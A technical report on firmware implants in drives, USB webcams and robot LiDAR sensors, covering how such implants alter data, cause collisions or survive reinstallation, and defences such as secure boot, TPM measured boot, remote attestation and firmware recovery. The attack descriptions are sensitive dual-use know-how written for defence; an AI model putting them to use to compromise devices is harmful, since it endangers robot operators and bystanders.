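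According to the catalogue, the implant ran by substituting its own code for the master boot record, the first code that older PCs load from the drive. Those PCs did not verify that code. UEFI secure boot should reject such a substitution today, unless the attacker uses an old signed program with a known flaw, as BlackLotus did. Secure boot would not remove the altered firmware from the drive.

#### How hard such an implant is to build

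Costin Raiu, Kaspersky's lead researcher on the case, told Reuters there was "zero chance" of rewriting a drive's firmware from public information. He argued that the group must have had the makers' source code. Western Digital said it had not given its source code to government agencies, and the other makers would not say whether they had shared theirs with the NSA.

However, Zaddach and colleagues had altered a drive's firmware two years earlier, using only public information and reverse engineering. They concluded that such an attack was within reach of "moderately funded criminals". That may overstate the threat, because their prototype became unstable when it read several blocks in a row, and they had to test their full attack in a simulation. Making reliable implants for twelve categories of drive is much more work than making an unstable one for a single product. Source code would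 have helped the Equation Group a great deal, but Raiu was wrong to treat it as indispensable.

#### Checking and cleaning a drive

Raiu explained in the comments under Kaspersky's announcement on Securelist (2015) that drives have a standard way to write firmware but none to read it back. A program on the PC therefore can't hash the firmware and compare it with the genuine version. Reflashing the drive is also unreliable. Raiu reported that some areas of the firmware don't get updated, and that one update failed because the drive already had "the latest version". The drive's existing firmware handles the update, so an implant could interfere with the update. Kaspersky concludes that buying a new drive is easier and cheaper.

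Raiu suggested that drives should check signatures on new firmware, have a switch that blocks writing, and let owners read the firmware. Signature checks help only if they are sound. INCIBE-CERT's *CVE-2026-82876* (2026) describes a critical flaw in a Phison controller for solid-state drives. The controller checks a signature, but not against a key stored in unchangeable memory, so an attacker can get altered firmware accepted. A Jetson with burned fuses avoids this weakness because the fuses permanently set which key is used for the check.

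Marvell's *CVE-2026-34880* (2026) concerns a chip that connects drives to a computer. Software with sufficient privileges on the computer can rewrite the chip's firmware. Marvell says this access is built into the silicon and firmware can't disable it, so the remaining protection is keeping intruders from gaining those privileges.

### Webcams that accepted unsigned firmware

An altered drive can misreport its contents, and an altered USB device can also misreport what kind of device it is. A USB device reports its type when it is plugged in, and the computer normally accepts that report. At a conference in 2014, Karsten Nohl and Jakob Lell demonstrated that an attacker could reprogram common USB devices to pose as keyboards and type commands. This class of attack is called BadUSB.

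Eclypsium (2025) applied the idea to two Lenovo webcams, the 510 FHD and the Performance FHD. Eclypsium's Jesse Michael and Mickey Shkatov presented the work on August 8, 2025. Both webcams run Linux on a processor from the Chinese company SigmaStar, and neither checked signatures on new firmware. An intruder who had broken into a computer could remotely rewrite its webcam's firmware. The webcam would still work as a camera, but it could also act as a keyboard and type commands.

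If a technician then wipes the computer and reinstalls everything but leaves the webcam plugged in, the webcam can reinfect it. The webcam can also infect the next computer it is connected to. The technician should therefore unplug the peripherals before reinstalling, and check whether the malicious code returns only after they are reconnected. Otherwise, the returning code could be mistaken for an implant in the boot flash, as with robots that reinfect each other over Bluetooth.

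Lenovo's description of the webcam flaw CVE-2025-4371, reproduced in NVD's *CVE-2025-4371 Detail* (2025), says that an attacker needs physical access. Eclypsium says that control of the connected computer is enough. Eclypsium's account is more convincing because the firmware update reaches the camera over the USB cable, which software on the computer can use. The difference affects the severity score, which OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-4371* (2025) gives as 6.8 out of 10, assuming physical access. Someone who relied on Lenovo's description would wrongly conclude that a webcam in a locked office was safe.

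Eclypsium reported the flaw to Lenovo in March 2025, and Lenovo had released a corrected installation tool and firmware version 4.8.0 by the time of the talk. OpenCVE recorded no known exploitation as of August 2025. Eclypsium suspects that other Linux-based USB devices have the same weakness, but it tested only these two models.

A robot with a USB camera could be vulnerable to the same kind of attack if the camera accepts unsigned firmware. The robot's maker can reduce the risk by configuring the operating system to reject new keyboards, since a finished robot rarely needs one. This would not stop an altered camera from sending false images.

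### A LiDAR implant built with the maker's help

A LiDAR sensor sends the main computer a point cloud, a set of points in space that outlines the surfaces around the robot. In *Anywhere, Any-Stymie*, Duke University researchers Hallyburton and Pajic (2026) studied what an implant inside such a sensor could do. The manufacturer Ouster supplied its OS1-128 LiDAR sensors for the study, and its engineers helped the researchers put dormant malware into a special version of the firmware in a closed test environment.

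The implant sat between the sensor's signal processing and its output, where it could add false points, remove real ones or force the sensor into a fault state. It did nothing until the researchers activated it with a brief optical signal from a handheld device. Activating it required no access to the robot's network or operating system and no physical access to the sensor.

Most earlier attacks on LiDAR shone false laser pulses into the sensor from outside. The attacker had to aim precisely, match the sensor's timing and keep sending pulses throughout the attack, which is difficult with a moving vehicle. With an implant, the external signal only has to start the attack, because the sensor itself produces the false data.

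#### Range and speed

Activation worked indoors at about 150 feet (45 metres) and between floors of a building. Outdoors, it worked at 200 and 300 feet (60 and 90 metres) with the sensor standing still. To test activation in motion, the researchers mounted the sensor on the roof of an ordinary car and drove it past a stationary attacker at up to about 35 mph (56 km/h). For safety, the sensor was not connected to the car's controls.

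Hallyburton and Pajic write that every trial "ultimately activated the malware", but they report selected examples and no success rate per attempt. If activation takes several attempts, a passing car is a much harder target than a parked one. Activation failed through the window of a commercial building. Outdoors, ambient light sometimes activated the implant by accident, which could expose a real implant before the attacker wanted to use it. The researchers expect better engineering to reduce these accidents, but they did not test this.

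#### Three tests on an autonomous vehicle

The researchers then tested the implant on a tactical autonomous vehicle, a type built for military-style missions, running its normal production software. The vehicle followed GPS waypoints and used cameras and the same model of LiDAR. The researchers activated the implant from about 100 feet (30 metres) away while operators supervised.

| Manipulation | What the LiDAR sent | What was in the vehicle's path | Result |
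|---|---|---|---|
| Forced fault | No data | Nothing | Emergency stop |
| False objects | Person-like obstacles | No such obstacles | Evasive manoeuvres, then an aborted mission |
| Hidden object | Free space | A traffic barrel | Collision |

The emergency stop looked like an ordinary sensor failure. Identifying the attack would have required a low-level forensic examination of the sensor, and an owner who saw only the vehicle's health report might simply have restarted the vehicle.

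The collision is more worrying because the vehicle's safeguard did not apply. The software halted the vehicle when the LiDAR stopped sending data, but in the collision test the sensor kept sending data with the normal format and timing, and only the points from the barrel were missing.

### Why healthy cameras did not prevent the collision

The vehicle used sensor fusion, combining its LiDAR data with images from unaltered cameras. Whether this catches the LiDAR's error depends on how the software resolves disagreements between the sensors.

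As a simplified example, let *l* be the LiDAR's evidence for an obstacle and *c* the cameras' evidence, each between 0 and 1. The vehicle brakes if

*wl* + (1 − *w*)*c* > 0.5,

where *w* is the weight that the software gives the LiDAR. Suppose *w* is 0.8. If the implant hides a barrel that the cameras see clearly, then *l* = 0 and *c* = 1, the sum is 0.2, and the vehicle drives on. If the implant invents a person where the cameras see an empty road, then *l* = 1 and *c* = 0, the sum is 0.8, and the vehicle brakes.

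Giving the LiDAR a high weight is reasonable in normal operation because a LiDAR measures distance directly, while a camera image needs more interpretation. Hallyburton and Pajic consider the vehicle's behaviour consistent with a high LiDAR weight, but they did not examine its internal calculations, so other explanations remain possible. The cameras' software may not have recognized the barrel, or it may have served mainly to work out the vehicle's position. Fusion failed on this vehicle, but the test does not show that it would fail with every combination of sensors.

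Changing the rule has drawbacks. If the vehicle brakes whenever either sensor detects an obstacle, it stops for the hidden barrel, provided the cameras recognize it, but also for phantoms and every false alarm from either sensor. If it brakes only when both agree, phantoms no longer stop it, but one blinded sensor is enough to cause a collision. With only two sensors, the software may also be unable to tell which is wrong.

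### Why a new perception model would not help

The implant alters the data before they reach the model, so a new model with verified weights would still receive a point cloud without the barrel.

In a separate experiment, Hallyburton and Pajic altered point clouds to include a false person and fed them to a person-detection model that they had trained on clean data. The model worked well on genuine scenes. In one recording, it detected the false person in every frame in which the figure was walking. In a longer recording, it did so in 6,148 of 8,006 frames, or 77 percent. Its average confidence in the false person was 0.35 and 0.37 in the two recordings, while its median confidence for real people was 0.21. The density of the false points was within five percent of that of real pedestrians, so a simple density check would not have exposed them.

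The model worked as its makers had trained it to. One that relied more on cameras might have missed fewer hidden objects, but switching to it would have meant redesigning the robot's perception rather than repairing it.

The owner has to clean or replace the sensor itself, and a replacement is safe only if it doesn't contain the same implant. Hallyburton and Pajic point out that one compromised firmware image could end up in a whole production run, so a spare sensor might be infected too.

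### Three gaps in the protection of sensor firmware

Secure boot and signed firmware should keep unauthorized code out of a sensor. Hallyburton and Pajic identify three gaps in that protection.

A vehicle's main computer typically has a hardware root of trust and a verified boot chain, but these don't extend to the sensors. A LiDAR may have no secure boot of its own. If it also provides no evidence of which code it is running, the main computer uses its point cloud without being able to verify the firmware that produced it. The Lenovo webcams had the same gap.

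If malicious code gets into firmware before the maker signs it, as it did in the Keenadu tablets, the maker's valid signature covers that code too. An attacker who steals the signing key can also give malicious firmware a valid signature.

A signature typically covers the main firmware but not the calibration tables, settings and maintenance data that also affect a sensor's output. A LiDAR, for example, needs calibration values to convert its raw measurements into positions. If someone changed those values so that every obstacle appeared a metre further away, a vehicle using the sensor might brake too late, even though all the code was correctly signed. Technicians often need to change such data in the field, so the maker can't simply lock it.

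The researchers identified these gaps by analyzing how the industry works, without surveying products. They don't say how many LiDAR models lack secure boot, and they didn't try to bypass the protections on Ouster's commercial firmware. But the argument is plausible, because robot makers usually buy sensors from other companies and rarely see the source code.

### How far the study reaches

The largest limitation is that the researchers assumed the most difficult step, getting the implant into the sensor. A real attacker would have to do this without the help of Ouster's engineers, by compromising a supplier, an update channel or a maintenance tool. Hallyburton and Pajic state that they introduced the weakness by hand and that it doesn't indicate a vulnerability in Ouster's products or supply chain. They nevertheless conclude that the evidence "demonstrates that globally sourced sensing components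 are vulnerable to malware insertion". That conclusion is too strong, because they demonstrated what malware can do once it is in a sensor but only argued that it could be inserted.

The Equation Group rewrote the firmware of parts with no known help from their makers, and in the Keenadu case malicious code entered an official firmware image. Neither case involved a LiDAR, but together they make it reasonable to assume that a well-resourced attacker could compromise a LiDAR's firmware. The assumption is much less plausible for an ordinary thief, who has easier ways to stop a delivery robot.

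The vehicle tests were also limited to one vehicle and one LiDAR model, and the researchers demonstrated each effect once. Another vehicle might weight its sensors differently or carry radar as well. The tests at 300 feet and 35 mph did not involve the autonomous vehicle, so nobody has shown a collision under those conditions. Outsiders cannot easily check the vehicle results because a partner's confidentiality rules prevented the researchers from releasing the video. The researchers also withheld the altered firmware, a sensible precaution against misuse that makes independent replication harder.

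They raise the possibility that one strong transmitter could activate implants in many sensors at once. They did not test this, and an attacker would first have to infect those sensors.

### Defences and their limits

Hallyburton and Pajic prioritize protecting the sensor itself with secure boot, signed firmware and a hardware root of trust. These measures would close the gap in the webcams and make it much harder to alter a LiDAR after it leaves the factory. They would not detect malicious code added before the firmware was signed. To address that risk, the researchers recommend vetting suppliers, buying from more than one source and having independent experts audit the firmware. Audits are difficult because sensor firmware is usually proprietary and a few malicious lines can look like ordinary signal processing.

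The researchers next recommend sensor attestation, in which the LiDAR regularly sends the main computer a signed report showing that it is running approved code. If the check fails, the vehicle can stop before it acts on the data. This could have exposed an implant added after the sensor left the factory, provided the part of the sensor that signs the report had not been compromised. It would not detect an implant in an officially approved image, and it would detect altered calibration data only if the report covered that data. The researchers also warn that attestation must not delay the sensor's data too much or introduce new points of failure. A vehicle that stops whenever a report is late may be less safe in traffic than one without the check. Attestation is not yet standard for sensors, so a robot maker would have to request it from the supplier.

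The researchers recommend cross-checking the sensors against each other only as a secondary defence. An attacker inside the LiDAR can shape the false points to match the scene, so a filter that looks only at the point cloud has little basis for detecting them. Comparing the LiDAR with another sensor is more promising because the implant doesn't control the cameras, but the researchers did not measure how well any such check would detect their implant. They describe existing defences as "misaligned" with the attack "rather than defeated by it", so a check designed for this attack might do better.

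Cross-checking is still worthwhile for robots already in use, because a software update can add it without new hardware. When the cameras and the LiDAR disagree about a nearby obstacle, a slow delivery robot can stop and ask a human operator to look. Stopping does little harm on a pavement but could be dangerous on a motorway. Cross-checking also gives an attacker an easy way to halt the robot, though that is usually better than a collision.

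## Measured boot, remote attestation and recovery

Secure boot blocks unapproved code but leaves no evidence of what ran. An owner who wants that evidence needs measured boot, in which each boot stage records a hash of the next, and remote attestation, in which another machine checks the hashes. Neither removes an implant, so the owner of a robot that fails the check still has to restore clean firmware or replace a part.

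### How a register accumulates measurements

The records are only useful if an intruder can't rewrite them later. PCs and servers usually keep them in a TPM (Trusted Platform Module), a chip or firmware component that stores measurements and signs reports of them. As Lacko and Švenda explain in *TPMSpy* (2026), a TPM has 24 measurement registers, and no program can write to them directly. A program can only send the TPM a measurement *m*, which the TPM combines with the register's existing value:

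new value = H(old value || *m*)

The sign || means placing one value after the other. Engineers call this operation extending the register.

A robot might start in three stages: boot firmware, a bootloader and the Linux kernel. Read-only code in the processor measures the firmware, the firmware measures the bootloader, and the bootloader measures the kernel. Each measurement happens before the measured program starts. The table uses made-up four-digit hashes to compare a clean robot with one whose bootloader an intruder has altered.

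| Step | Clean robot: measurement | Clean robot: register | Altered robot: measurement | Altered robot: register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-on | None | 0000 | None | 0000 |
| Read-only code measures the firmware | 7c1e | a3f8 | 7c1e | a3f8 |
| Firmware measures the bootloader | 52d0 | 19b7 | d835 | 6e2c |
| Bootloader measures the kernel | e94b | c604 | e94b | 8f51 |

The genuine firmware sends the altered bootloader's hash, d835, to the TPM before the bootloader runs. Both robots have the same kernel measurement, but their final register values differ because the values already differed before the kernel was measured.

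Once running, the altered bootloader can send the TPM any measurement. To hide the change, it would have to find a value *x* for which H(6e2c || *x*) = c604. With four-digit hashes, trying some 65,000 values would probably be enough. SHA-256 has 2<sup>256</sup> possible results, and nobody knows a practical way to find such an *x*. Restarting the robot clears the register, but then the firmware measures the altered bootloader again.

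Real machines spread the measurements over several registers, with 0 to 7 for the platform and 8 to 15 for the operating system. On a machine that follows the standard, altered firmware changes register 0 or 1 and an altered bootloader changes register 4, so the changed register gives a rough idea of which component was altered.

Measured boot can also expose programs that secure boot accepts, such as the old Windows boot program on the diplomats' PCs. The old program's hash differs from the corrected version's, so a machine checking for the current version would have detected the substitution.

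### One attestation, step by step

D'Onghia and Lioy distinguish three roles in remote attestation. The attester is the device under examination, the verifier checks its report, and the relying party decides whether to trust the device. One server can be both verifier and relying party.

Suppose a warehouse robot asks to join the control network at the start of a shift.

1. The verifier generates a random number *n* that it has never used before and sends it to the robot.
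2. The robot's TPM signs its register values together with *n*, using a private key that stays inside the TPM: *q* = Sign(private key, H(registers || *n*)).
3. The robot returns *q*, the register values and the event log, which lists the measurements in order.
4. The verifier checks the signature, traces the key's certificate to a TPM manufacturer it trusts, and confirms that the report contains *n*.
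5. The verifier repeats the extend calculation for every entry in the log and checks that the results match the signed register values.
6. It compares each entry with its reference values, which are the hashes of the approved versions.
7. It applies the owner's policy and sends the result to the control network, which admits the robot or refuses it.

The random number prevents an intruder from resending a report made before the infection. The verifier also has to know which key belongs to which robot, or an intruder could send a healthy robot's report in place of an infected one's.

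The robot with the altered bootloader fails attestation whichever log it sends. If the log contains the altered bootloader's hash, d835, the calculation gives 8f51, which matches the signed value, but d835 is not among the reference values. If the log contains the genuine bootloader's hash, 52d0, the calculation gives c604, which doesn't match the signed value.

The log also keeps the list of reference values short. A robot with twelve measured programs, each with three approved versions, has 3<sup>12</sup> = 531,441 approved combinations. With the log, the verifier needs only 36 hashes. But the log reveals exactly which versions a robot runs, which would help an attacker choose a flaw to exploit. The robot should therefore send it over an encrypted connection.

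The signatures have to remain secure for as long as the robot is in service. D'Onghia and Lioy recommend moving to methods that a future quantum computer could not break. For secure boot, they prefer hash-based signatures, whose security is well understood. A chip maker has to make this choice before manufacture, because the code for the first signature check is fixed in the boot ROM.

### DICE for small devices and SPDM for parts

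A motor controller or a cheap sensor may not have a TPM. DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine) is a standard that gives such devices an identity without one. According to MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues (2026), in *MJOLNIR*, it derives keys from a secret unique to the device and from measurements of the firmware. In simplified form, with device secret *d* and firmware stages *m*<sub>1</sub> and *m*<sub>2</sub>:

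*k*<sub>1</sub> = F(*d*, H(*m*<sub>1</sub>))

*k*<sub>2</sub> = F(*k*<sub>1</sub>, H(*m*<sub>2</sub>))

F is a one-way function, so someone who learns *k*<sub>1</sub> can't compute *d* from it. The boot ROM computes *k*<sub>1</sub>, blocks access to *d* until the next restart and passes *k*<sub>1</sub> to the first stage. That stage computes *k*<sub>2</sub> for the second stage and erases *k*<sub>1</sub>. If an intruder alters the first stage, both values change, along with any signing key derived from them. The altered firmware can still sign a report, but not with the genuine version's key.

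An ordinary update changes the keys too. Makers can handle this with a small early stage that rarely changes and signs a certificate for each new key. The change also helps if an intruder uses a flaw in the second stage to steal *k*<sub>2</sub>, because the corrected version gets a new secret that the intruder can't compute from the stolen one. A leak of *d* is much worse, because *d* normally stays the same for the life of the device.

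SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) is a standard set of messages for checking the parts inside a machine. The main computer or a security chip requests a part's certificate, sends a random challenge and receives signed measurements, much as the verifier does with the whole robot. MacDonald and colleagues describe OpenPRoT, an open-source project that uses SPDM. Its firmware runs on security chips that check a server's other parts before letting them start.

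A robot's main computer could check a LiDAR in the same way if the sensor supports attestation. The result must also reach the outside verifier. If the main computer forwards only a summary such as "LiDAR approved", an intruder who controls that computer can fake it. The main computer can prevent this by forwarding the sensor's own signed response to the verifier's challenge.

### What a passing report leaves open

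A passing report is strong evidence that the robot started approved versions of the programs it measured, but much weaker evidence that the robot is free of malicious code.

The measurements describe programs as they were when they started. The October 2026 flaw in UEFI's network booting let an attacker alter genuine firmware in memory after it had started, so the firmware's measurement could still have matched the expected value. D'Onghia and Lioy describe a partial remedy, the Linux kernel's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), which also measures files when programs access them later. An owner could set it to measure the model weights too. But IMA measures files, so it can miss a program that an attacker changes only in memory.

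An attestation report also omits parts the robot didn't measure, such as a motor controller, so the owner needs both the result and a list of what the robot measures.

Approved code can be vulnerable or malicious. A verifier using the makers' reference values would have accepted both the NVIDIA script that ONEKEY exploited and the official firmware images of the tablets infected with Keenadu.

Some robots, such as Unitree's, have no reference values. The owner can record the hashes of a new robot and compare subsequent reports with them. This detects later changes, but if the robot arrived with an implant, the implant becomes part of the reference.

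An intruder who replaces the code that takes the first measurement can make it report the genuine version's hash, and all later measurements may then look normal. Designers therefore put that code in read-only memory. Lacko and Švenda also cite attacks that reset certain TPMs while the machine keeps running, which lets an intruder fill the registers with clean measurements.

### How operating systems use the TPM in practice

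Getting the reference values right is difficult even for well-known systems. Lacko and Švenda ran operating systems in a virtual machine with a software TPM and used a program called TPMSpy to record the traffic between the virtual machine and the TPM. TPMSpy ran outside the virtual machine, so the operating system couldn't interfere with the recording.

They focused on systemd, the software that starts services on most major Linux distributions. They started 1,000 times with each version from 245 to 258, released between 2020 and 2025. They also recorded Ubuntu, three versions of Fedora, and Windows 11.

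The recordings agreed with the systems' event logs, but the documentation was less reliable. Systemd's boot program could measure the kernel's start-up options from 2016, but the documentation didn't mention this until 2021. Version 251 then moved the measurement from register 8 to register 12. A verifier still expecting it in register 8 could have rejected every updated machine.

IMA and several systemd services also record their measurements in separate files instead of the main event log, so a verifier that receives only the main log can't reproduce the values in the registers they extend. On a Fedora system with an encrypted drive, some measurements the researchers expected from the documentation did not appear. The measurement of the drive's encryption key appeared only after they turned it on.

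The study used only virtual machines, so it provides little evidence about the boot firmware on a particular robot's board. The researchers did not interpret the firmware's measurements because vendors rarely document them. TPMSpy also can't detect an unmeasured program, because it triggers no message to the TPM. The researchers found no common pattern of TPM use across systems, so a fleet owner has to work out reference values for each system and version separately.

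### Searching the root of trust for flaws

Attestation assumes that the root of trust works correctly, but its own firmware and hardware can contain mistakes. MacDonald and colleagues built Mjolnir, a set of AI agents that search for such mistakes. They tested it on six targets, totalling 72,200 lines of code, from three open-source projects: Caliptra (a root of trust for data-centre chips), OpenTitan (a security chip used in Chromebooks) and OpenPRoT.

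The agents first summarize the project's design and receive a short description of the attacks it must withstand. They then examine each file, merge duplicate findings and try to refute the rest. For each remaining finding, an agent writes a test that should trigger the flaw in the project's own test environment without changing the production code.

The context matters because the usual signs of a flaw can be misleading here. OpenTitan's code checks some values twice and stores true and false as long bit patterns, so that a brief electrical disturbance can't easily turn false into true. A reviewer unfamiliar with this might call the second check redundant. Conversely, Caliptra's firmware once accepted certain commands without checking whether the caller was authorized to issue them. That flaw caused no memory error, so a tool that looks only for crashes could have missed it.

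A test of how much Mjolnir misses used 34 known flaws in Caliptra, all fixed after the AI models' training data ended. Mjolnir found 10 with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 17 with Gemini 4 Argon. The best single agent without Mjolnir's pipeline found 7 with Flash and 12 with Argon. With Flash, Mjolnir's agents initially found 18 of the flaws, but its review wrongly dismissed 8.

The projects' maintainers also confirmed 64 findings as previously unknown flaws, but the number of distinct flaws is probably lower because 37 of the findings come from repeated scans of the same Caliptra firmware with three models, and the researchers did not remove duplicates between scans. The count also includes missing safeguards that an attacker could exploit only with some further ability, such as physical access to the chip.

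When more than one expert judged a finding, they agreed on whether it was a flaw only 51 percent of the time. The researchers settled 26 disputes by checking the source code and accepted 20 of the findings. Without the disputed cases, Mjolnir's precision with Flash would still have been perfect, but the sample would have fallen from 24 findings to 18.

A Mjolnir scan cost between about $8 and $180, which is cheap compared with manufacturing a flawed chip. Maintainers confirmed all five findings in OpenTitan's hardware design, where developers can correct such flaws only before production. Three projects now run Mjolnir on proposed code changes, and it checked more than 800 changes in four months. It can't replace human review, since even its best run missed half of the known flaws.

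### Restoring clean firmware

Regenscheid's 2017 draft, which NIST published in final form in May 2018 as SP 800-193, is based on three principles. Protection means that only authentic updates can change the firmware, detection means noticing when it has changed anyway, and recovery means restoring it. A maker can call a whole machine resilient only after applying all three to every part the machine needs to start and work. In a robot, that would include the motor controllers. A part too simple to check or repair itself may rely on another part to do so.

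The most convenient way to recover is to restore the firmware from a clean copy inside the device. The draft recommends protecting this copy independently of the running firmware, so that an attack on one does not corrupt the other. The second copy of a Jetson's boot software doesn't meet this recommendation by itself, because it shares a flash chip with the first.

A clean recovery copy can also be too old. Regenscheid warns that restoring the version the intruder exploited may start an "attack/recovery cycle". The maker therefore has to keep the copy current with signed updates and prevent a return to versions with known flaws. Recovery also has to cover settings, since restoring only the code would leave altered ones in place. Generic factory settings might not be enough, because some values, such as a LiDAR's calibration, may be specific to the individual sensor.

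If the device can't repair itself, a technician can rewrite its firmware from outside. Some devices allow this only after someone proves physical presence by pressing a button or moving a jumper (a small connector on the circuit board), which malware can't do. A click in a remote console doesn't count. But a button offers little protection on a delivery robot, because a passer-by can press it. The draft cautions against relying on physical presence where physical security is weak.

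The technician should save the altered firmware before overwriting anything, because it may be the only evidence of how the attack worked. If nobody can rewrite the firmware reliably, the remaining option is to replace the part, which also preserves the evidence if the owner keeps the old one.

OpenPRoT's *Firmware Resiliency* summarizes all three principles, but in June 2026 its sections on the project's own security chip and on connected devices still contained only "TBD".

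### Barracuda's advice to replace appliances

In 2023, the security company Barracuda told customers to replace compromised email gateways, appliances that filter an organization's email. Intruders had been exploiting a flaw in them since October 2022, according to Dark Reading's *Barracuda Warns ESG Appliances Need Urgent Rip & Replace*.

Barracuda discovered the attacks on May 19 and began distributing patches within two days. Mandiant, a security company which investigated the case, reports that the intruders quickly changed their malware and added new ways to stay on the appliances. On June 6, Barracuda advised customers to replace affected appliances "regardless of patch version level" (quoted by AusCERT, an Australian security response team). CISA's *Barracuda Networks Releases Update to Address ESG Vulnerability* (2023) passed the advice on to US organizations.

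Rapid7's *CVE-2023-2868* (2023) inferred that the malware might survive a complete wipe. The suspicion was reasonable, but nobody appears to have published evidence of an implant in the appliances' firmware. Replacement can make sense even without such an implant, because the intruders were adapting to each repair and customers had no easy way to prove that a closed appliance was clean. SecurityWeek reports Mandiant's estimate that the attacks had compromised about 5 percent of the appliances, so the replacement advice did not apply to every unit sold.

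Even replacing an appliance could fail, because a backdoor called Depthcharge could infect the new one through configuration data that the owner copied from the old one. TechTarget reports that Mandiant concluded the intruders had anticipated replacement and prepared backdoors for it. Cybersecurity Dive dates the first use of Depthcharge to May 30, a week before Barracuda advised replacing the appliances. As with Cisco's firewalls, it was safer to set up the clean device from scratch.

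Replacing a whole robot because of one suspect computer costs far more than replacing an email gateway, which a technician can swap in an afternoon. A robot maker can help by putting the computer and its storage on a module that owners can exchange.

### Attestation in a fleet of robots

Unlike most data centre servers, a robot in a mine or on a farm may be out of contact for days, so a remote verifier can't send it a fresh challenge. One solution is a small verifier on site. Another is to bind the key to the model weights to the TPM's registers, a method PCs often use to unlock encrypted drives. The TPM releases the key only if the registers contain the expected values, so the weights stay locked if a boot stage has been altered, even without a network connection. Recovery should not depend on the network either. Regenscheid recommends supporting both local and network recovery where possible.

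Some robots run for weeks without restarting, so their attestation reports can contain today's random number but boot measurements from last month. A planned restart before attestation gives the verifier newer measurements, but it may erase memory-only malware before anyone can examine it.

Updates create false alarms unless the verifier has the new version's reference values before the first robot installs it. If a key is sealed to the TPM's register values, the robot also has to reseal it to the new values before the update takes effect, or it will lose access to the data the key protects. During a gradual rollout, the verifier has to accept both the old and the new version, then stop accepting the old one if it has a known flaw.

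Even a low false-alarm rate can overwhelm staff. Suppose 500 robots attest every hour during a 16-hour day, for a total of 8,000 checks. If one check in a thousand wrongly fails, there are eight false alarms a day, or about 2,900 a year. If only one robot a year is actually compromised, operators will soon learn to dismiss the alarm. Attesting once per shift would produce far fewer false alarms, but compromises would take longer to detect.

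Robots also contain parts from many suppliers, and the robot maker depends on each of them for reference values. A repair shop may fit a genuine replacement sensor whose firmware is newer than any version on the maker's list. If every robot with a new version fails attestation at once, a missing reference value is likely, though a compromised update could look the same. If only one robot fails, a recent repair suggests that the new part is the cause, while a failure without any recent change warrants further investigation.

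The hardest case is a robot that fails attestation while moving. Cutting power could make a humanoid fall on someone or a drone crash. Letting the robot continue means relying on software that may be compromised, and the same software may control the normal stopping procedure. A separate safety controller, with its own verified firmware and the authority to bring the robot to a controlled stop, reduces the reliance on that software.

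The owner should also treat a missing report differently from a bad one, because a robot that drives behind a steel shelf may just have lost its connection. If a report is missing, the robot could finish a low-risk task and return to its dock. If a report contains an unknown boot hash, the fleet system can withdraw the robot's network access, have the safety controller stop it in a suitable place and send a person to it. If every robot had to stop after any missing or bad report, an attacker who could disrupt the verifier could halt the whole fleet.

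Most of these problems are smaller if the robot attests at its dock before each shift, when its refusal to start harms nobody. Automatic recovery is then practical, and Regenscheid notes that it is faster when an attack hits many machines at once. Manual recovery gives an administrator time to collect evidence. A fleet owner can combine the two by keeping the first few robots that fail attestation for examination and restoring the others automatically once a firmware version without the exploited flaw is available.
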